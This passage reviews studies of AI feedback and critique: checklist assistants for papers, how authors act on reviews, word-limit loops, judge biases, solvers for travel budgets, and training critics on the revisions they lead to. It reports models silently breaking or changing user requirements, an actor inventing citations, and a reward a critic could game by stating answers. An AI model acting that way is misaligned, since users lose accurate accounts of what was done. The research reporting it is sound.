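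Ratings, plans and actual changes matched most closely in an experiment at NeurIPS 2024. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors feedback from GPT-4 before they submitted their papers. The conference requires authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions on topics such as limitations, error bars and computing resources, and GPT-4 assessed each answer against the paper.

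Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% said they would change their paper or checklist. Their expectations beforehand had been higher. Of 52 written comments about problems, 20 were about inaccuracies, often requests for things the authors believed were already in the paper, and 14 were about the assistant being too strict. Five authors said the feedback was useful but they could not use it because their papers were already at the page limit.

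Those five agreed that the additions would be good to have but decided against making them, two judgments that a single rating combines. The survey did not ask about limits, so other authors may have been in the same position without mentioning it, and five in 52 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The five could still have used the feedback, because an author at the page limit can always cut something. They may have judged that nothing was worth cutting, not looked for cuts, or had no time before the deadline. A suggestion that named a cut would have helped those who had not looked, and perhaps those who had no time.

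The assistant typically made four to six points per question, or roughly 60 to 90 per paper, and told each author that between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers needed improvement. Authors who received more of these verdicts rated the assistant about the same as those who received fewer. There is therefore no sign that the ratings reflected the amount of work requested, but the range is too narrow to rule out an effect.

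In 39 of the 40 cases where an author resubmitted a paper to the assistant, the author had rewritten at least one explanation in the checklist. More than half of the rewritten explanations had at least doubled in length. The checklist is an appendix, so authors could expand it without cutting anything from the main text. They may well have chosen the changes that took the least effort.

A much larger experiment found that feedback people praised had little effect on how often they revised their papers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. The team emailed AI feedback on about half of these papers to their authors. Participants described it as clear and useful. Within a month, the papers in this group had an average of 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039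 in the control group. That is a relative increase of about 13%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers.

The praise may still have been sincere. Many authors probably never opened the email, the feedback came one to five months after they had posted the paper, and a month is a short time to revise. The control group received no email, so the email might also have prompted some revisions just by reminding authors of their paper. Wang and colleagues also did not link each author's opinion to that author's revisions. Still, the preprint site has no tight page limit like the one that stopped the NeurIPS authors, which suggests that time was scarcer than space for these authors.

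### Which requests authors accept

Authors have less freedom to ignore reviewers when a journal is deciding whether to publish. Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, examined 1,430 comments on 40 papers, mostly in public health and on research integrity. Leaving out praise, 82% of the comments led to a change, but the share depended heavily on the request:

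| What the reviewer wanted | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | 113 | 93.8% |
| More information or detail | 99 | 90.9% |
| A new topic | 32 | 62.5% |
| Other literature | 69 | 44.9% |
| Different or additional analyses | 43 | 37.2% |

Authors mostly accepted requests they could carry out quickly. They may also have thought the analyses less valuable, and they usually explained their refusals. The study has no helpfulness ratings, and one researcher classified all the comments. But the results suggest that, as in code review, a critic could get more comments accepted by making only small requests.

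About 5% of the reviewers' comments asked authors to write more concisely or to remove something. After review, 80% of the papers were longer, and the average length rose from 4,326 words to 4,724. The abstracts hardly changed in length, which Stephen attributes to the word limits journals commonly set for them. Where authors had room, they mostly met requests by adding text, so reviewers did not need to say what to cut.

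Authors can address a review comment without editing the text of their paper. In *ARIES* (2023), a collection of paper revisions matched to the review comments that prompted them, authors addressed 78% of the comments that called for action, but only 43% led to edits that the researchers could find in the text. Authors answered another 28% only in their reply to the reviewers, and the remaining 7% led to changes that the text did not show, such as new figures.

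### Does it help to offer a solution?

Students' comments on one another's essays provide evidence about short texts. In *Explicating peer feedback quality and its impact on feedback implementation*, He and Gao (2023) studied 110 Chinese graduate students who wrote 250-to-300-word essays in English. Each student commented on three other essays and then revised their own. Trained assistants, not the students who received the comments, gave each of 5,606 comments two scores from 0 to 3, one for accuracy and one for how much the comment could improve the essay.

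The students acted on 47% of the comments. They used fewer than a fifth of the worst comments and more than 60% of the middling ones, but ignored 52% of the best. He and Gao's explanation is that the best comments often concern the argument or organisation, which take more effort to change than grammar.

The word limit may be another reason, though the study did not test this. One of the comments with the top score for potential said that an essay lacked two paragraphs, and proposed splitting one paragraph into three and adding counter-arguments. That could be good advice, but a 300-word essay has little room for it, and the comment did not suggest anything to cut. The scoring scale did not cover whether advice fit the limit, so a student who ignored the comment may have made a reasonable choice.

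Comments that offered a specific solution were slightly more likely to lead to a change. The difference disappeared once He and Gao accounted for the comments' accuracy, their potential and whether they were about content or language. Solutions were much more common for language errors, which are easy to fix anyway. Earlier studies they review found that offering solutions sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. General advice without a solution, such as a reminder to watch the punctuation, made a change considerably less likely.

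Explanations may make students think better of feedback without making them more likely to act on it. *Effect of peer feedback on academic writing* (2018), a summary of research at Leiden University, reports that explanatory comments contribute to students' sense that feedback is adequate. He and Gao found that explanations had no significant effect on whether students acted on a comment. But explanations were rare in their data, and the two studies involved different students, so this is weak evidence.

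None of these results shows that feasible alternatives don't work. A solution in He and Gao's study could be as small as replacing a comma with a full stop and didn't have to specify what the writer should give up.

### What a rating can show about a trade

A rater who sees the critique but not the length limit can judge whether the missing material matters, but not whether it matters more than what the writer would have to cut to make room for it.

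Suppose two critics review the 300-word medicine leaflet. The first says it lacks a warning about other drugs and a note on the trials. The second mentions only the warning and proposes cutting 20 words each from dosing, side effects and history. A rater who doesn't know about the word limit could reasonably prefer the first critique, because it reports two real omissions instead of one and doesn't suggest shortening the dosing instructions. But the second critique leads to the better leaflet, worth 62 points instead of at most 60.

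Telling raters about the limit would help them see that there is no room for the two additions and mark down a critic who ignored this. But they might then give too much credit to any critique that names a cut. For example, "Replace the side effects section with the warning" is specific and fits the limit, but it makes the leaflet worse. To notice this, a rater has to imagine the new leaflet and compare it with the old one.

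If raters see both the original and the revised leaflet, they don't have to imagine the revision. They also don't need to see the critique, so padding it would no longer raise its score directly. If the original already fills the length limit and the revision obeys it, the revision can't be much longer, so a general preference for longer texts has less influence. Raters may still overlook what was cut, because a missing sentence is harder to notice than a new one. Marking the deletions would reduce this risk.

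Comparing the two versions measures the actor's skill as well as the critic's, because a skilled actor can revise well from vague advice and a careless one can carry out a good trade badly. Critics with higher ratings do not necessarily lead to better revisions, and a single revision may reflect luck. Developers would need the same actor to revise from each critique, preferably several times, which takes far more work than asking for a score.

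Ratings would still be useful for questions that a reader can answer from the critique and the work alone, such as whether a criticism is true and clear, and how much the fault matters. After revising, authors could also report what they cut to make room for each addition. None of these studies matched additions with cuts, although the authors at the page limit had evidently thought about the trade-off.

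## Checking that an alternative fits the limits

Before anyone compares a revised leaflet with the original, somebody has to check that the revision still fits in 300 words. A program can do that without error, but other checks are less certain:

| What to check | How to check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Count them | People may count differently |
| Money or time | Add up the prices or hours | The prices or hours may be wrong |
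| Balance between competing aims | Compare the versions and judge | Judges may disagree |

Word counters may differ on whether "follow-up" is one word or two, but a count is exact once everyone uses the same counter. Checking a budget takes arithmetic, and the total is only as reliable as its figures. Hotel prices can be looked up, but the length of a new experiment has to be estimated. No calculation can show whether a warning matters more than part of the side effects section unless somebody has already put a value on both.

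### Keeping to a word count

Strong models now keep to a generous word range almost every time. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to critique each of 1,227 photographs from an online forum three times, in 50 to 150 words. Of the critiques, 80.1% were in range and the rest were too long. GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B complied every time, while three small, older models did so less than half the time.

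The models did worse when the prompt also listed aspects of a photograph to consider. For the seven models the team tested both ways, the average share in range fell from about 74% to 63%. The list probably gave the models more to cover in the same space, much as a complaint about an omission does for a writer.

A text can meet the word limit and still be unusable. With the list in its prompt, one small model stayed within the word range 72% of the time, but 92% of its critiques had no closing punctuation. The system had cut most of them off mid-sentence, and many of these fragments would have passed a word-count check.

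Hitting a particular length is harder than staying inside a wide range. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* in a tenth of each article's length. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst. Most drafts that missed were too short, and the worst model's typical draft was less than a quarter of the target length. The prompt asked for "at most" a certain number of words, so these short drafts stayed within the limit, but they left room for useful facts. That is a good reason for a checker to report unused space as well as overshoot.

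The team then corrected the lengths with a simple loop:

1. The model writes a summary, and a program counts the words.
2. If the count is within 10% of the target, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the program tells the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model rewrites the summary.
4. If five drafts fail, the model starts again with a lower stated limit, although the program still checks against the real one.

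This worked for 796 of the 800 summaries, and the other four ended within 17% of their targets. The models needed between 1.4 and 5.1 rounds on average. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) explain that such loops suit length well because a program can measure it accurately and calculate exactly how far off a draft is, while other revision schemes often suffer from poor feedback.

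They also found that the small model Llama 3 8B controlled the number of words much better than the number of characters. So if a form allows 1,500 characters, it helps to ask the model for about 238 words, based on the 6.3 characters per word they measured, and then count the characters.

The counter shows only how much to cut, so if the leaflet ran 60 words over, a model could meet the limit by deleting most of the side effects section. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their loop checks length, not whether the important content survives.

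### Judging texts of equal length

Fixing the length also makes judging fairer. Zarei's team had four AI judges compare the summaries in pairs. Among pairs in which a judge chose a winner, the longer summary won about 74% before the team controlled the length and about 57% afterwards. The typical difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. The study had no human ratings to show how much of the judges' original preference for longer summaries was deserved.

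Once the lengths were nearly equal, the order of the summaries had a large effect. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the result in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Developers can detect this bias by running each comparison in both orders.

The team also had the judges assess four qualities separately. Letting the judges call a tie and making them write an analysis first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But they then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because they called ties. These judges were therefore little help in measuring small differences between texts of the same length.

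Even with both improvements, the judges were least consistent about informativeness, which is how much of the important information a summary keeps. The typical rate of disagreement between the two orders was 43% for informativeness and 4% for fluency. This is a problem for judging trades, because a trade changes which information a text includes. Different judges also agreed only moderately on overall preferences, with a kappa between 0.29 and 0.52.

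### Self-checking compared with exact checking

Developers could ask the model that wrote a revision whether it meets the limits, which would save them from writing a checker for each one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this idea with GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, using 100 puzzles of each kind:

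- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using only a set number of colours.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of problem with misleading names for the objects and moves.

In one version, GPT-4 checked and criticised its own answers and tried again. In another, an exact program did the checking, for up to 15 rounds. The exact program either said only that an answer was wrong or also named the first error. The team also tried asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times with no feedback, stopping when the program accepted an answer. The table shows the share of puzzles solved:

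| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-checking | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | Repeated attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. When a correct answer is rejected, the next attempt may well be wrong. An exact checker never rejects a correct answer, so using one cannot lower the original score.

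The researchers conclude that the content of the feedback made very little difference and that most of the gain came from many attempts and a reliable checker. This fits three of the puzzles, but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Repeated attempts without feedback reached only 68%. Specific criticism seems to have helped a lot when GPT-4 was already fairly good at the task, but not when it could rarely solve the puzzle.

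GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well current models would check these puzzles. But a model's opinion is still a poor substitute for a calculation that takes almost no compute. A critic that proposes cutting 60 words should have a program apply the cut and count the remaining words.

### Planning a trip within a budget

Travel planning tests many limits at once. TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, has 1,225 requests for trips within the United States. A plan has to satisfy the traveller's requirements, such as a budget or a type of accommodation, as well as common sense. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, report how early models did:

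| Method | Trips that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gathers information and writes a plan | 0.6% |
| o1-preview receives the information and writes a plan | 10% |
| o1-preview works with external critics and checkers | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus writes code for a solver | 93.3% |

A solver is a program that takes exact requirements and either finds a solution or proves that there is none. In Hao's system, the language model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code, and the solver does the planning. On a set of 1,000 trips, this method succeeded 93.9% of the time.

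The solver's answer is guaranteed to meet only the requirements that the language model writes into the code. If the model leaves out the budget, the solver may return a trip that is over budget but meets all the requirements it was given. Results therefore depended on the choice of model, and the success rate fell to about 67% when Mistral Large replaced Claude 3 Opus. Solvers can also be slow, and 1.3% of the 1,180 requests exceeded the team's 30-minute time limit.

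Researchers still use TravelPlanner, often with old models. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o for its baselines. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, gives a better idea of what newer models can do. It tests 15 models on 533 feasible trips and 267 infeasible ones. The researchers invented the flights, hotels and prices so that a program could check everything exactly, and they made sure that every feasible trip had at least one plan that would earn full marks.

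GPT-5.6, the best model they tested, produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the possible trips, and the median model did so for 6.6%. These figures understate how well the models obey fixed limits, because GPT-5.6 failed mostly on needs that travellers had not stated, such as facilities suited to a particular kind of traveller. It missed such needs in 53.7% of the trips where they applied, but passed each of the other checks, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time. The team didn't test any Claude models, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

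When a trip was impossible, a model had to refuse and name which of three reasons applied: the traveller had asked for something that didn't exist, no airline flew a required route, or the budget was too low. GPT-5.6 named the right reason 97% of the time, and the weakest model did so 23% of the time. But a traveller who learns only that the budget is too low still doesn't know what to change.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

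An impossible limit needs a different response from a tight one. *SEIF* (2026), which describes a method for training models to follow instructions, treats instructions as conflicting only if no possible output could satisfy them all. Under this rule, asking for one sentence that forms three paragraphs is a conflict, but a tight word limit, such as fitting the warning into a 300-word leaflet, is not.

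Programs can catch some impossible combinations of requirements before a model starts work, when the requirements are formal enough for a program to compare. The test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) automatically blocks nine pairs of requirements, including a bullet list that forbids numbering and an ordering that needs it.

Suppose a traveller wants to stay three nights in a $250 hotel and spend no more than $900, and the cheapest flight costs $300. The trip would cost

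3 × $250 + $300 = $1,050

which is $150 over the limit. Given these requirements, a solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of requirements that cannot all be met together. Here the core consists of the three nights, the $250 hotel and the $900 limit. The flight price is a fact that the traveller can't change. Relaxing any one of the three requirements makes the trip possible:

| Change | Cost of the trip | What the traveller gives up |
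|---|---|---|
| Stay two nights | $800 | A night |
| Choose a $180 hotel | $840 | A more expensive hotel |
| Raise the limit to $1,050 | $1,050 | Another $150 |

Each of these alternatives is feasible and has an explicit trade-off, although only someone who can change the limit can choose the last one. The calculation also shows that any hotel up to $200 a night would fit, since $600 is left for three nights after the flight.

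Finding the smallest set of requirements to relax takes more work when there are several clashes. Suppose the traveller also wants to arrive on Friday and leave on Sunday, which allows only two nights. A solver can search like this:

1. Test all the requirements together. The solver reports that the number of nights, the hotel and the spending limit clash.
2. Pick the smallest set that includes something from every clash found so far. Any one of the three will do, so try the hotel.
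3. Drop the hotel requirement and test again. The trip is still impossible, because three nights don't fit between Friday and Sunday.
4. Pick again. Only the number of nights is part of both clashes, so it is the only single requirement that could resolve them.
5. Drop the number of nights and test again. Two nights in the $250 hotel fit the dates and cost $800, so the search is over.

The result relaxes as few requirements as possible, because every repair has to relax at least one in each clash. However, the repair with the fewest changes may not be the one that disappoints the traveller least. If the dates weren't fixed, the solver would find three repairs that each change one requirement, and it would have no basis for choosing among them.

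### Turning a clash into a suggestion

Hao's team used unsatisfiable cores to help travellers repair impossible requests. When the solver finds no plan, it passes the clashing requirements (the unsatisfiable core) to the language model. The model can look up more information before suggesting a change. In one example, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the model searched for cities with flights and suggested one as a new destination. The user can accept, refuse or state a preference. The model then changes the code, and the solver tests the new request.

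The team tried this with GPT-4 on 39 impossible international trips and 12 impossible trips adapted from TravelPlanner. One simulated user agreed to every suggestion, while each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. Within 20 rounds, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of the international cases and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner cases.

Without the solver, the success rate was about 25% on both sets. That comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the version without it had to make all its suggestions at once, while the full system could keep trying. A more informative comparison shows that knowing which requirements clashed helped the model find a repair. When the solver still tested each request but did not identify the clashing requirements, success within ten rounds fell from 78.6% to 63.7% on the international trips.

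On the international trips, the system also succeeded far less often when users refused its proposals, with a rate of 92.3% for the user who agreed to everything but only 61.5% for the user who wouldn't raise the budget. Raising a budget resolves almost any clash over money, so a system could come to rely on it if users never object. Asking for more pages is a similarly easy fix for a critic of written work.

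In these experiments, a revised request succeeded if it was possible and met the user's one firm condition, even if it didn't get the user the best available trip.

### Whether models mention the clash

A repair is useful only if the user learns that there is a problem. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added contradictions to 100 writing instructions. One required an email of exactly five sentences and later at least ten. When models were asked directly whether instructions contained a conflict, the best were DeepSeek-R1, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 87.3%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 67% on most of these tests.

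The same models often didn't mention conflicts in the instructions when they were simply asked to follow them. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models tested this way, flagged conflicts to the user in 45% of cases, usually by requesting clarification and otherwise by choosing a resolution and explaining it.

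An explicit request to look for conflicts fixed most of this but created false alarms. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the instructions with a conflict, but also about 40% of those without one. This is again a trade-off between precision and recall, which supports using an exact checker wherever the requirements allow one.

Newer models seem better at pointing out when requirements conflict. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. When a user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. Qwen's and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. These tasks differ from the artificial contradictions in the 2025 test, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure progress precisely. Still, the results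 suggest that some models already behave as a good critic should, at least when users state their requirements in a conversation.

This habit may be hard to teach by example. Song's team trained a small Google model on 258 of Claude Opus 5's conversations, and its overall behaviour moved only slightly towards Claude's. That result combines 23 kinds of behaviour, so training aimed specifically at conflicts might work better.

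### Who sets the exchange rate

To choose among the three repairs, someone has to decide how much a night, a better hotel and $150 are worth relative to one another. The leaflet's shadow price measured what extra words were worth, but only because the example gave every passage a value in points. The traveller's requirements contain no such values, so a solver can't make the comparison.

A language model can try to guess which preference a buyer would give up most readily. Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, tested this by having three small models talk to simulated buyers about roughly 120 requests that no car in a catalogue matched. The most accurate method was right 56% of the time. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time for buyers with four preferences and 50% of the time for buyers with two, so the conversations helped, but not enough to let the model decide alone. Larger models may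 guess better, but a buyer who has never had to choose between fuel economy and price may not have said anything that shows which matters more to them.

A model that changes a requirement without telling the user makes this choice anyway, sometimes for poor reasons. He et al. found that when two instructions conflicted, models were more likely to follow the later one. The order of the sentences in our traveller's request could therefore affect whether the model shortens the stay or picks a cheaper hotel. In the word-count loop, the model makes similar choices about which facts to drop, and these stay hidden if nobody compares the drafts.

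A critic can make the decision easier and still leave it to the traveller. It can leave out repairs that give up more than necessary, such as cutting the stay to two nights and also moving to the $180 hotel when either change would be enough. It can also state how the remaining options differ. Three nights in the $180 hotel cost $40 more than two nights in the $250 one, and the traveller gets an extra night but a cheaper room throughout. Someone attending a three-day conference would probably take the extra night, while someone celebrating an anniversary might prefer the better hotel.

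The decision belongs to the person whose trip or text it is. If an employer set the $900 limit, the traveller can still choose between the shorter stay and the cheaper hotel, but has to ask the employer for the extra $150.

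## Rewarding critics for the revisions they lead to

Developers can reward a critic for the revision its critique leads to, instead of relying on helpfulness ratings. In principle, this reward accounts for anything the actor gave up to follow the critique, because the judge scores the whole leaflet and not just the request for a warning. But the critic can only learn about trade-offs from this reward if the actor had to make one.

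### Several critiques of one draft

The method has five steps:

1. The actor writes a draft.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of it.
3. The actor revises the same draft under each critique, sometimes more than once.
4. A judge or an automatic test scores the revisions.
5. Training makes the critiques that led to better revisions more likely and the others less likely.

Using the same draft and the same actor for every critique keeps the comparison fair, because no critique benefits from an easier draft or a more skilful actor.

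Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). They score a critique c by its critique utility, the probability that a judge prefers the actor's revision to the draft y₀ for the task x. They estimate it from M revisions:

CU(c | y₀, x) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

Here yⱼ is one of the revisions the actor wrote after reading c. The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the draft. The team used five revisions per critique and had the judge compare each with the draft in both orders, giving ten verdicts per critique. Six wins, two ties and two losses would give a utility of (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

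Critique utility differs slightly from revision gain because it measures how often the revisions win, not by how much. A critique that reliably leads to a tiny improvement can score higher than one that usually leads to a large improvement but sometimes fails.

Training then moves the critic towards this target:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(CU/β)

The constant β controls how far the critic may move from its original behaviour, and the team set it to 0.1. Suppose the critic was originally equally likely to write two critiques, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.5. In the target distribution, the first would be about 55 times as likely as the second (exp(0.4/0.1) ≈ 55).

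The method takes a lot of computation. With four critiques per draft, the actor writes 20 revisions and the judge makes 40 comparisons. Using fewer critiques and revisions made the results only slightly worse.

### RCO on five tasks

Yu's team trained five critics on drafts by four old Llama models. For comparison, it also trained critics on direct preferences, for which a judge model picked the better of two critiques without seeing any revisions. The table shows critique utility, multiplied by 100, on 2,500 new prompts. Its trained critics started from Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

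| Task | No critique | Untrained 8B critic | 8B critic trained on critique preferences | 8B critic trained with RCO | Untrained 70B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| Summarisation | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 | 86.3 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Code | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
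| All five | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 82.2 |

RCO improved the 8B critic on every task, while training on critique preferences made it slightly worse overall. The RCO critic also did about as well as an untrained 70B critic. A judge model scored these comparisons, but RCO also helped on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers are either right or wrong. The actors' first drafts were right 42% of the time. After one revision, this rose to 54% with no critique, 58% with the untrained 8B critic and 71% with the RCO critic. The untrained 70B critic did better, at 76%.

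Three doctoral students also compared critiques and revisions for 200 drafts. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of the critic trained on preferences by only 38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties, but they preferred the revisions its critiques led to by 47.5% to 27%. Pairs of students agreed on 73.5% to 79.5% of the revisions but only 58.5% to 63% of the critiques. Revisions may therefore give a more reliable training signal as well as a more relevant one.

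The critic trained on preferences tended to write more thorough analyses with vaguer suggestions. In one case it asked for citations to academic studies, and the actor, which couldn't look any up, invented material. Asking for citations may seem reasonable to a judge who sees only the critique, but a judge who sees the revision can mark down the invented material. Rewarding critics for the revisions they lead to can therefore discourage some demands the actor can't meet.

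### Rewarding correct verdicts too

In mathematics, a critic can also learn from whether it judges the draft correctly. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 examples. It then correctly judged 80.6% of solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, up from 51.8% before fine-tuning. But its critiques hardly helped the actor, which solved 14.4% of the problems on its first attempt and 15.0% after revision. The critic often found an error without explaining how to fix it, and it sometimes reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

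Tang's team therefore continued with reinforcement learning, using two rewards:

reward = R_verdict + λ × R_revision

The first is 1 if the critic correctly says whether the solution is right, and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of eight revisions that reach the correct answer, and it counts only when the solution was wrong and the critic said so. The team trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps, which was quick because the actor didn't have to write revisions. They then trained with λ = 1 for 300 more steps.

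The actor's score after revision rose to 21.2%, 6.8 points above its first attempt. The reward for revisions accounts for only a small part of that gain, since the score still reached 19.6% when the team kept λ at 0 in the second stage as well. On two other sets of competition problems, the reward added 1.3 and 2.1 points. With a stronger model as both actor and critic, the second stage raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two scores.

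Rewarding critics for revisions also encourages them to state the correct answer, since a critique that does so would probably receive the maximum reward. The team removed examples from the fine-tuning data that risked revealing the answer, but the reward formula doesn't penalize critiques that do this.

Critique-RL, another method from 2025, also has two stages, first training the critic to tell good work from bad and then adding a reward for the revisions. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, applied this idea to web pages, with a single model as writer, critic and reviser. A program tests each page in a browser, for example by clicking its buttons. The critic sees the page's code but not the test results. The second-stage reward includes

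H(c) = average test score of the revisions − test score of the draft

which is the revision gain, averaged over three revisions. The team compared several rewards on two benchmarks:

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, but the model still revises | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Correct verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Revision gain only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
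| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Rewarding only the revision gain did worse on WebRise than having no critic. One possible reason is that an untrained critic's diagnoses are often wrong, so early in training the differences between the resulting revisions are mostly due to luck. These scores also reflect changes in the writer and the reviser, because all three roles share one model.

### Better critics and better actors

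Essays and stories have no correct answer to check, and the actor's ability matters a great deal. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes two experiments on 1,000 writing tasks from a benchmark called WritingBench. In one, the same actor revised the same drafts after reading critiques from a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, the critiques stayed the same, and a smaller or a larger actor did the revising. The table shows the change from the smaller model to the larger one, on ten-point scales:

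| What the team changed | Rated quality of the critique | How well the revision followed it | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| A larger actor | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics got higher ratings in all five comparisons. They also increased the revision gain in all five, but by very little, and a larger actor helped much more.

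The paper's examples suggest why better-rated critiques added so little. One task asked for a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as tightening wordy lines and echoing an earlier image at the end, and the actor made them. The larger critic asked for a redesign with varied line lengths, a seasonal progression, a quiet ending and 12 to 14 lines. Its critique got a higher rating, but the actor borrowed only a few of its images, kept several clichés and wrote 17 lines, one over the task's limit.

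In these examples, the actor often failed when several changes had to fit together. A trade requires this, since the actor has to add something in one place and remove enough elsewhere to compensate. The team chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

### Scoring the critique and the revision together

The same team designed a reward called the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAISCORE. A judge model reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, and gives four scores from 1 to 10:

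- **Critique quality:** whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable.
- **Uptake:** whether the revision follows the critique.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the revision is better on the point the critique raised.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the critique and the revision keep to the original task.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The four earlier scores are meant to make the judge consider each question before deciding, and no formula combines them. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

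For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the actor revises once under each. Training uses the advantage of each critique, which compares its reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first critique more likely and the last one less likely.

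Rewards of 4, 3, 3 and 2 give the same advantages, so the critic learns as much from the best of four poor critiques as from the best of four good ones. This matters for teaching critics to make trades, because if none of the four critiques proposes a cut, training still reinforces the best of them. The critic has to propose cuts occasionally before this method can teach it to do so more often.

### Training the critic and the actor in turn

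A critic that suits one actor may not suit the same actor after more training, so the team alternated between training the two for three rounds. In each round, it trained the critic on the current actor's revisions. The actor then used the updated critic to revise a new set of drafts, and a judge, without seeing the critiques, picked the revisions that were better than their drafts. The team trained the actor to prefer these revisions to the drafts, so that its first drafts would be more like the revisions.

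The actor, Qwen3-8B, started with a score of 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. These are its scores after training on revisions from different critics:

| Critic that guided the revisions | Actor's score |
|---|---|
| Untrained 120B model | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded when the revision beat the draft | 75.63 |
| 8B, rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.96 |
| 8B, rewarded with TAISCORE, trained in turn with the actor | 76.72 |

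The actor wrote the scored texts without any critique, so the rise from 72.33 to 76.72 measures how much its first attempts improved, not the gain from one revision.

The 8B critic trained with TAISCORE led to a better actor than the 120B critic did, on this benchmark and on all five of the paper's other measures. The lead on this benchmark was only about half a point, but human readers saw a clearer difference. On 50 prompts, the majority preferred the 8B critic's result 35 times and the 120B critic's 7 times. The 8B critic had the advantage of being trained as a critic, which the 120B model was not. It had also learned from the 120B model's judgments, because that model served as the judge in its training.

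Matching the critic to the actor also helped. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic trained for it, and 74.62 and 75.08 with critics trained for two smaller actors.

### How much credit a critique deserves

The quality of a revision depends on the actor's skill as well as the critique, since a capable actor may improve the work without help and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice.

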